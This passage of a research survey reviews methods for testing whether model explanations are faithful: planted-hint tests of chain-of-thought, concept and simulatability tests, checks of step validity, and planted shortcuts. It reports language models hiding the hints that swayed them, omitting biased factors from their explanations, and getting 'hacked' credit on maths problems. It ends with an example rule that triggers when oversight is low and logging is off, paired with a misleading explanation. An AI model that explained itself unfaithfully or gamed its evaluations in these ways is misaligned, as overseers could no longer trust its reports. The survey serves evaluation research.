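In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) use explanations to construct the follow-up input and then compare only the predictions. They tested small language models on film reviews, news articles and software issues. Their explainer, occlusion, works like word omission but masks words instead of deleting them. In one relation, a larger language model weakens or removes the most influential word, such as by changing "superb" to "good". In the other, it inserts a distracting word. The prediction should stay the same in both cases.

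This works only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. Chen and Besenk therefore use a second model to check that each version of the text implies the other, and a third to check that the edited version reads naturally. The checks remove most of the apparent failures. When Chen and Besenk deleted words from film reviews, 17.57% of the edits changed the prediction of one model, DistilBERT, but only 1.71% both changed it and passed the checks.

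The abstract reports that explanation-guided testing finds 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler strategies. Most of that gain seems to come from the language model's rewriting. The figure matches the average success rate of the two rewriting methods with occlusion (3.70%) divided by that of three rule-based methods (1.61%), and half of the rule-based runs used occlusion too. A fairer test of the explanations keeps the rewriting and changes only how the target word is chosen:

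| Edit by the language model | Word chosen by occlusion | Word chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken or remove a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Insert a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Only the first of the two differences is statistically significant. Explanations help a little when the edit targets an existing word, but choosing at random works almost as well.

Some of the verified failures may also be false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The edit passes both checks, but a classifier that switches to "negative" is arguably right. In a human evaluation, 94.7% of the edits that passed the check on meaning kept their label. (The printed counts fit this figure only if two column headings are swapped, as the other results suggest.) The remaining 5.3% is about as large as the share of edits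 that produce a verified failure, and an edit that changes the label is more likely than others to change the prediction. Chen and Besenk call the results candidate failures.

The individual failures are more informative than the totals. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Removing the word "bug" made a model misclassify an issue that still contained an error message. Both models had learned to rely on these terms as shortcuts, which the test exposed by removing them.

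### Questioning a program-repair model

In automated program repair, a language model fixes a faulty program and explains the fix. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, present MetaReJ, which looks for incorrect explanations by questioning the model about variants of the program. The test has four steps:

1. MetaReJ rewrites the faulty program in two ways. Five variants keep the original bug, for example by rearranging the conditions, and five have a different bug, for example after changing "at least 0" to "more than 0". It runs existing tests to confirm which is which.
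2. The model sees its original fix and explains how to repair each variant.
3. For each new explanation, the model answers whether it also applies to the original program. It should answer yes for the first five variants and no for the other five.
4. A wrong answer counts as 1 and "not sure" as 0.5. If the average is above 0.5, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

Suppose the model wrongly answers "no" for three of the first five variants, wrongly answers "yes" for three of the others, and is unsure about one. The score is 6.5/10 = 0.65, and the explanation fails.

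To evaluate this, annotators with several years of programming experience labelled 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, spending about three minutes on each, and judged 69.3% of them incorrect. The table uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

| Repair system | Correct explanations | Incorrect ones flagged | Correct ones passed | MCC | Correct among all that passed |
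|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 13% | 72% | 77% | 0.34 | 28% |
| ReInFix | 43% | 50% | 91% | 0.43 | 58% |
| MORepair | 29% | 70% | 72% | 0.39 | 50% |

The existing methods in the comparison, made for general question answering, reached an MCC of at most 0.17. MetaReJ's fail verdicts are usually right, but its passes are weak evidence of correctness. A ThinkRepair explanation that passes is still more likely to be wrong than right.

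Both kinds of variant are necessary. MetaReJ flagged only 11–31% of the incorrect explanations without the variants that have a different bug, and it passed as few as 9% of the correct ones without the variants that keep the bug. The choice of variants within each kind also matters. MetaReJ groups similar variants and takes one from each group. In a supplementary experiment, picking them at random instead reduced the MCC for ThinkRepair from 0.42 to 0.04.

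The score is useful evidence that an explanation is incorrect. In Nguyen Tung and colleagues' data, it averaged 0.73 for incorrect explanations and 0.10 for correct ones. They present it as a lower bound on the probability that an explanation is incorrect, but that would hold only if a model that had explained a bug correctly never made a mistake on the follow-up questions. Because the average for correct explanations was above zero, the score is not a strict bound.

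MetaReJ also does not directly test what it flags. Its prompts contain the original fix and the new explanations but not the original explanation, so replacing that explanation with nonsense while keeping the fix would not change the score. The test measures how well the model understands the bug, which evidently correlates with explaining it correctly, but not whether the explanation is faithful to how the model arrived at the fix.

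Misses occurred most often because the model's answers consistently supported its wrong reasoning. Nguyen Tung and colleagues call such a model "stubborn" and describe this as a well-known limitation of methods that compare several answers.

### Shortcuts that survive every comparison

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be just as consistent. Suppose the newsgroup classifier labels a post as atheism because of "Posting", "Host" and "Re" in the header. Paraphrasing the post's body does not change the header, so the prediction and the reasons stay the same. An added sentence about the weather does not become a main reason. Removing the header words lowers the probability, as the third relation requires. A second classifier trained on the same posts probably relies on the same words. The first classifier passes all four tests, and it passes the third because the explanation is faithful.

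A relation can catch the shortcut if it changes only the post's header. The tester could give a post from the atheism group a header from the Christianity group and require the prediction to stay the same. If the probability of atheism falls from 0.98 to 0.30, the classifier relied on the header. Putting the atheism header on a Christian post tests the same dependence in the other direction. Tung and colleagues did something similar when they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review.

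This relation requires the opposite of the third, although the edit can be identical. If deleting the header words lowers the probability, the explanation passes because it named words the classifier used, but the classifier fails because a mail header should not affect the answer. If the probability stays the same, the explanation becomes doubtful and the tester has found no evidence against the classifier.

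Someone still has to decide that the header should not matter, so these relations need a standard of plausibility, which the other relations mostly avoid. An explanation can help the tester choose what to move. LIME lists "Posting", a person or a tool like TOKI judges the word unrelated to atheism, and the tester writes a relation that moves it. Moving the whole header is safer than moving the single word, because "Host" and "Re" may be enough to keep the prediction at atheism if they remain, and the classifier would then pass again.

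## Explanations that language models write about themselves

LIME, a program separate from the newsgroup classifier, explains the classifier's answers by running experiments and giving each word a score. A language model explains its own answer in a paragraph without scores, so a tester can't weigh good reasons against bad ones as TOKI does. The model under test also writes the explanation, so a fault in the model can distort both the explanation and the answer. Because language models learn from human writing, their explanations nearly always sound reasonable. A model that filed a post under atheism because of the word "Posting" would probably write about the post's arguments against religion.

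A plausibility oracle would pass that prediction, so most tests of written explanations check faithfulness first. Testers can choose from at least five faithfulness tests besides sufficiency scores and the repeated questioning of program-repair models. All of these additional tests compare what a model writes about its decisions with how those decisions change.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

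Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, usually called a chain of thought, can influence the answer because it is part of the text the model uses to produce it. A justification written after the answer cannot influence it, and can be accurate only if the model has some information about how it reached the answer.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared reasoning written before an answer with justifications written after it. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. Reasoning from before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications from after it added only 3 to 4.5. Naming the single most influential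 word, the kind of evidence TOWER and TOKI use, changed the share by about one point at most and sometimes lowered it.

Much of the benefit of the earlier reasoning seems to come from information about the passage. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predicting Llama's own answers by 24 points, and that of predicting the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. In one printed example, GPT-5-mini has to predict an answer about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the reasoning it receives starts with the observation that the passage does not mention this office. Unless the original question was also about this office, GPT-5-mini was reading the model's reasoning about the same question whose answer it had to predict.

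Writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that the model uses it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes single steps from the reasoning of 16 models and checks whether the answer changes. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of steps changed the answer when removed, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the share was 74–88% on five of six tasks. But a strong model may not need any written steps for an easy problem, and removing one of two good arguments for an answer does not change it. A low share therefore shows that the answers rarely depended on a single step, but the steps could still be an accurate account of how the model reached them.

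### Adding a hint that changes the answer

The best-known test plants an influence and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway language models without appearing in their explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
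2. It answers the question again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. If it switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as an influence.
4. A judge decides whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If $y$ is the first answer, $y_h$ the second and $h$ the hinted option, the rule for a single explanation is

$$D = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } y \ne y_h = h \text{ and the explanation acknowledges the hint} \\ \text{fail} & \text{if } y \ne y_h = h \text{ and it does not} \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

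Researchers report the share of passes among the decided cases. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that add text to the question produced 10,276 switches. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission more often (79.4%) than a reminder that they had given the hinted answer before (35.5%). An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a different model version and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the gap.

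Changing only the judge can change the result substantially. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 69.7% figure by judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, gave 82.6%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. Reasoning can mention a professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, so a tester has to decide in advance whether a mention is enough. Young compared the two procedures with each other but not with human labels.

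The test also assumes that the hint caused the switch. Young's sixth hint, which adds no text and only moves the hinted option to first place, produced 186 switches in 5,976 attempts. If about as many answers switched by chance under every hint, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches that Young attributes to the reminder of an earlier answer. In those cases the model would have had nothing to acknowledge. Asking the original question several times would show how often answers switch without a hint.

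The result also depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. That is possible, but the prompt only asked them to select an option, so the final answers may omit the hint because they are short.

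Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the best models no longer follow such hints, which leaves the tester with few switched answers to judge. They report that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Young's models still followed between 20% and 45% of the hints on average, so the test still has some use, at least for models like these.

### Why an omission is not always a fault

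Suppose a hint points to option C, so the model considers C first, finds a real argument for it and writes that argument down. The argument may have determined the model's answer, even though the model would not have looked for it without the hint. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the hint, but what it includes may still be accurate.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse these two things. In their own hint test, at least 80% of the explanations from three small models failed. When they replaced the failed reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. A causal analysis also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. These results show that the answer sometimes depended on the written reasoning,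 but a reader could still come away with the wrong idea of why the model chose C.

They also sampled many explanations for each question. If $n$ samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model came close to 90% at 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. More samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or in marks next to the options. Zaman and Srivastava take a rise in the score as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. This reading is generous because the score can rise even when most explanations omit the hint. If 4 of 20 samples mention it, the score is 20% for one sample and about 90% for eight, but a user who reads one explanation will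 still find no mention of the hint four times out of five.

Every explanation leaves something out, so a tester needs a way to decide which omissions matter. One option is to ask whether knowing about the missing influence would have changed the tester's judgment of the model's reasons. If a bank's model rejects a loan partly because of the applicant's sex, an explanation that mentions only income leaves out a factor the bank prohibits. But few people would fail an explanation for not mentioning that the model was slightly influenced by the order in which the form lists two debts.

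### Comparing the named concepts with the influential ones

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change facts already in the question instead of planting a hint. In their first example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited traits, skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of trials.

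To turn this into a measurement, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept $C$ with the value $c$ in question $x$ is

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{C}'$ contains the alternative values and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's answers move when $c'$ replaces $c$ (0 if they don't move at all). The explanation-implied effect, $EE(x, C)$, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and the changed questions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all concepts in the question, so it runs from -1 to 1.

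One question describes two volunteers at a library bake sale, a low-income man who asks for help with the measurements and a rich man who double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say which man is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / named | GPT-4o: effect / named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / named |
|---|---|---|---|
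| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | -0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations gave the ambiguity of the men's behaviour as the reason for its answer. But when the experimenters removed the men's wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made it decline to choose, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training. In this case, the explanation left out a good reason to decline, one that most people would approve of.

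GPT-4o's faithfulness score for this question is -0.34, although the correlation between its three pairs of numbers is -0.5, because Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pulls each question's score towards those of the other questions. Claude's three effects are all 0.03, so no correlation can be computed at this precision, and its score of 0.45 probably reflects the other questions more than this one.

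A pass/fail rule for single concepts seems better than passing a model whenever its score is clearly above zero. Under the score rule, only GPT-3.5 would pass, since the 90% intervals for the other two models include zero. Yet GPT-3.5 was influenced by the men's wealth and hardly ever mentioned it. A tester could instead fail a model if any concept has an effect of at least 0.2 and appears in fewer than 10% of its explanations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o would then both fail, and the tester would know that wealth was the reason.

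On 30 medical exam questions, the average scores were between 0.30 and 0.50. For one patient, Claude's answer depended most on her mental state on arrival (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned this. They always cited her vital signs, which affected the answer less (0.07). The models are old and the samples are small. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 50 responses to every version of every question.

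### Predicting answers to changed inputs

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues converted rows from seven public datasets into questions, for example about whether a patient has heart disease. One model answers and explains. Five other models then predict its answer to a similar case, which differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictors' average accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is

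$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%, because it closes 9 of the 30 missing points. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the average gain for each model was between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 points of raw accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants, although the size of the benefit depended on how the experimenters constructed the changed questions.

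The baseline $A_0$ is essential. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) gave a language model only the task description and the class names, and on several datasets its guesses still had agreement scores above 0.7 with the model it was predicting. Subtracting the baseline removes this advantage, but a predictor that relies on its own knowledge may also ignore a good explanation, which would make the gain too low.

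Mayne and colleagues also checked whether a model's own explanation is better than one from a different model that gave the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. This is some evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack, but any capable model could provide most of the benefit by explaining why someone might give that answer.

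The average also includes bad cases. Mayne and colleagues classed about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, as "highly misleading" ("egregious" in their online summary), meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. For the larger models the share was about 7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

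That explanation clearly should fail. But the definition does not require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so some of the 5–15% may be cases that all five predictors would have got wrong anyway. A fairer rule would fail an explanation only if most predictors were right without it and wrong with it. The tester would also have to check that the model answers consistently, because nobody can predict an answer that changes from run to run. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, and even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%.

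### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A model can also explain a decision by describing what would have changed it. If it rejects a loan application and writes "with an income of £40,000 I would have accepted", the tester can set the income to £40,000 and run the model again. This counterfactual explanation is valid if the model now accepts, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough.

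Validity gives a pass or fail directly. To test minimality, the tester has to know where the model's decisions change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible by using tables small enough for a model to classify every possible row. The tester can then compare the size of the proposed change, $d(x, x')$, with that of the smallest change that works, $d^*$, and pass the explanation if it is valid and $d(x, x')/d^*$ is below some limit.

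Suppose the applicant earns £24,000 and the model accepts anyone who earns at least £31,000. The smallest increase that would change the decision is £7,000. "With £80,000 I would have accepted" is valid, but the applicant learns very little from it because the increase is eight times as large as necessary. "With £26,000 I would have accepted" is more informative but false. In the 2025 study, models given no further instructions usually wrote valid counterfactuals that were far from minimal. When asked for minimal ones, they typically made changes too small to alter the prediction.

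An invalid counterfactual is hard to excuse because it is a specific, false claim about the model's own behaviour. However, the test shows that the model can't identify its threshold correctly, and an explanation that gives no threshold, such as "the income was too low", could still be true.

### Stated and fitted priorities

If a model makes many similar decisions, a tester can work out its priorities from the decisions and compare them with the stated ones. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices per model and theme,

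$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's level on attribute $f$ minus B's, and $\beta_f$ is the fitted weight. The attribute whose product $\beta_f d_f$ most favours the predicted choice is the fitted driver.

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety. Efficacy contributes 1.2, durability 1.0 and safety -0.9, so (with $\beta_0 = 0$) the formula predicts A, and efficacy is the driver because it contributes the most. A strict rule would fail a model that named durability, even though durability contributes almost as much as efficacy. It would be fairer to fail an explanation for naming another attribute only when the leading attribute is well ahead.

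On new problems, the fitted formula predicted 80.4% of the language model's choices, and the attribute that the language model named matched the formula's driver in 61.0%. Errors in the formula explain some of the mismatches. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver favours an option that the language model rejected, so a sensible reason for the actual choice can't match it. If none of the matches come from those cases, the agreement rate in the rest is about 76%. In a related comparison that used the actual choice, the named attribute and the driver differed in 42% of the closest choices but only 11% of the clearest ones.

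The remaining disagreements seem to matter. In 314 cases where the stated and fitted attributes differed, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the question. Removing the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36%. So the formula was usually the better guide, though the stated reason often influenced the choice too.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

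Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If a language model gave this explanation, it might be a faithful account of how the model got the answer, but the reasoning would still be wrong. A model can also guess an answer and then write a valid proof that doesn't describe how it got there. Validity therefore needs to be tested separately from faithfulness.

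The strictest rule checks every step. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives the instructions for a language-model judge, which must mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is right. If $v_i$ is 1 for a valid step and 0 otherwise, then

$$D = \text{pass} \iff v_1 = v_2 = \dots = v_n = 1$$

A long solution can fail under this rule because the judge made one mistake. If each valid step has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly rejected, a flawless 30-step solution passes only 55% of the time.

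Language models can produce correct final answers far more often than correct reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was also right only 12.5% of the time for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and 0% for DeepSeek R1. These models are now old, and *Stress-Testing* finds that the gap is smaller in the largest and best models.

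*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct solution as "hacked" if it replaces the step the problem is meant to test with a guess, a search or a formula from memory. The share of hacked solutions was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct were hacked. GPT-5.5 scored 48.1% on final answers but 38.0% when hacked solutions didn't count.

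A hacked solution can still be valid, though. In the paper's main mathematical example, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size, tests the numbers nearby and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues object that the model used a numerical search instead of the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. The solution is valid mathematics, even though it doesn't show that the model can do number theory. Ren and colleagues' percentages therefore combine unsupported answers with some well-supported ones that used an unwanted method.

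The automatic judge also makes many errors. On 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates, it found 61% of the hacked ones, and based on the published rates, about a third of its flags were false alarms. Ren and colleagues call their results lower bounds because the judge misses some hacks, but its false alarms inflate the results. The sample deliberately included many flagged solutions, so these proportions may differ in ordinary use.

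When the experimenters told a model to avoid such shortcuts and allowed it to abstain, its accuracy on a hard set of problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. Most of the drop came from fewer shortcut answers, but the share of problems it solved correctly without shortcuts also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

### What a failure shows

The six tests fail explanations for quite different reasons, and each can also fail one when the model has done nothing wrong:

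| Test | What a fail suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Added hint | The explanation leaves out something that changed the answer | The answer switched by chance, or the explanation is accurate but incomplete |
| Concepts | The explanation leaves out an influential fact | The rewritten question changed more than one fact |
| Prediction | The explanation gives readers the wrong idea about similar cases | The predictors misread it, or the model is inconsistent |
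| Self-written counterfactual | The model made a false claim about its own behaviour | The answer varies from run to run |
| Fitted priorities | Another attribute accounts for the choice better | Two attributes were nearly equal, or the formula is wrong for this case |
| Checking steps | The written argument does not support the answer | The judge rejected a valid or unusual step |

The tests with the worst results look for one particular influence and fail an explanation that doesn't mention it, while the positive results are averages over thousands of predictions. These results are compatible because a model's explanations can close a third of the gap in prediction accuracy even if 7% of them mislead every reader and none mentions the professor in the prompt. The positive evidence is fairly convincing for someone who wants a general idea of how a model decides, but the averages are much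 less useful for a test oracle, which has to judge one explanation at a time.

The evidence on hidden social bias is mixed. Matton and colleagues found that the explanations of both GPT models consistently omitted people's social identity, whatever its effect on the answer. With newer models and a task about predicting income, Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. This is encouraging, but the same study measured the smallest gain from explanations, 6%, on moral dilemmas like the one with the swerving car, where people would probably care most about the reasons. The gain on diabetes was 43%.

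## Wrong verdicts: where they come from and how to count them

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and a classifier correctly marks the review as negative. LIME gives "broken" a score of 0.33, "refund" 0.30 and "arrived" 0.05. TOKI compares the total score of words related to the class with that of unrelated words, and it counts only "broken" as related. The other two words total 0.35, more than the 0.33 for "broken", so TOKI fails the prediction.

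This verdict could be wrong for four reasons. The classifier may ignore "refund", in which case LIME's score is wrong. LIME may give "refund" only 0.25 on the next run, and the prediction would then pass. The standard may be wrong, because wanting a refund is a good sign of a negative review. Or the threshold may be too strict, since 0.33 and 0.35 are nearly equal.

To find the cause, the tester can delete "refund", run LIME again, ask a person whether the word is a good reason, and move the cut-off slightly. These checks are worth doing before changing the classifier, because if the standard was wrong, retraining the classifier to ignore "refund" would make it worse.

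### Planting a shortcut to test the explainer

To find out how often an explainer is wrong, a tester needs predictions whose real reasons are known. Human annotations do not provide those reasons. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the outline of a bird in a photo cannot serve as the correct heatmap, because the model may also use the background.

To test an explainer, researchers add an artificial feature, called a shortcut, to the training examples of one class, train a model, and confirm that its predictions depend on the feature. They then check whether the explainer ranks the feature near the top. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version by Bastings and colleagues, who planted words in texts. It notes that this method gives a known answer about what the model relies on, which human-marked reasons alone cannot provide.

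Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not suspect it. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. In their experiments, they planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. To check that a model had learned to link the feature to its class $j$, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and measured

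$$P\bigl(f(x \text{ with the feature}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\bigr)$$

A model counted as relying on the feature if this was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every planted feature.

If a model relies on the tag, a correct heatmap highlights only the tag. The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. In each cell, the first number is for a model that relies on the tag and the second is for a model that ignores it.

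| Explainer | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second number should be much lower than the first, but often it is not. With plain gradients on the dog photos, the heatmaps highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. An oracle that fails every prediction with a highlighted tag would raise many false alarms here. Part of the similarity between the two numbers may come from the measure, which compares whole pictures. A mostly dark heatmap will resemble the mostly dark ideal no matter where its few bright pixels are.

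Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' heatmaps for images without a tag, which may be the only images an unsuspecting engineer has. They conclude that these heatmaps do not reveal the shortcut. For three of the four explainers, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. But an engineer with one model has nothing to compare its heatmaps with, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the explainers performed poorly even on images with the blur. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares models with and without a shortcut in a different way, and concludes more optimistically that some explainers can detect unknown shortcuts.

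Two hundred people then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Among people who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the classifier with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen.

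Later researchers have refined how shortcuts are planted. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests with text for using only extreme shortcuts, and introduces weaker ones with a known effect. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength by adding a coloured block to 0% to 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and training a new classifier each time. For each classifier, it subtracts the accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate from the accuracy on clean images. An explainer passes if its scores follow this gap, which is a stricter requirement than finding one very strong shortcut.

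Planting a feature in the data does not guarantee that the model uses it as intended. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that the correct explanations for artificial data may apply only to a perfectly trained model, so it builds the models by hand as well. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) instead looks for false alarms by making an irrelevant feature follow the right answer only in the test data. The model cannot have learned this connection during training, so an explainer that gives the feature a high score must be wrong.

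No known explainer does best on all of these tests. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, finds that no single method does best in all its settings. A tester should therefore plant shortcuts like those expected in practice and test the explainer on the same kind of model.

### Training a model to have good explanations

A developer can also use marked reasons during training, by penalising the model whenever its explanation highlights anything else, in the hope that it will stop using shortcuts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) tested this with pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures.

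They measured what the model relied on without using an explainer, by comparing its accuracy on pictures that contained only the clothes with its accuracy on pictures that contained only the shortcut:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothes}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

Penalising bad heatmaps raised the share of heat on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on pictures with a random shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points, and the change in $\Phi$ was small and inconsistent. Training the model on cut-out clothes with no background improved the heatmaps less, but it raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and clearly reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut, except when the shortcut was a tint.

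A plausibility oracle would therefore have preferred the model that had changed less. In one setting with the coloured square, combining both approaches improved accuracy, $\Phi$ and plausibility but made the heatmaps less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps had shifted towards the clothes more than the model had. Before this training, the heatmaps could be very faithful because they highlighted the square.

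The training used gradient heatmaps, and plausibility improved less for LIME and SHAP explanations. A tester who knows which explainer the developer trained with should probably use one of a different type. More generally, people can build models whose explanations look harmless while the models rely on something the explanations don't show.

*UNMASK* (2026) avoids this problem by testing a text classifier for a suspected shortcut without using an explainer. It looks at texts that contain the suspicious word but do not belong to the class the word usually goes with. If the classifier assigns these texts to that class significantly more often than texts without the word, it probably relies on the word. In the newsgroup data, the test would check Christian posts that contain "Posting".

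The strongest shortcuts have the fewest counterexamples. Among 1,000 newsgroup posts, about 220 would contain "Posting", and only about two of those would be Christian. That is too few for a reliable test, so the tester would have to create more by swapping headers.

### Language models with a known rule

*Pando* (2026) plants a decision rule in a language model instead of a shortcut. In one example, the model should answer "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A faithful explanation cites these facts. The unfaithful one instead cites the facts that the user was unauthorised, the request was complex and the user's trust score was low. These are all true of the case and sound at least as reasonable as the real rule, so a plausibility oracle would probably pass both explanations.

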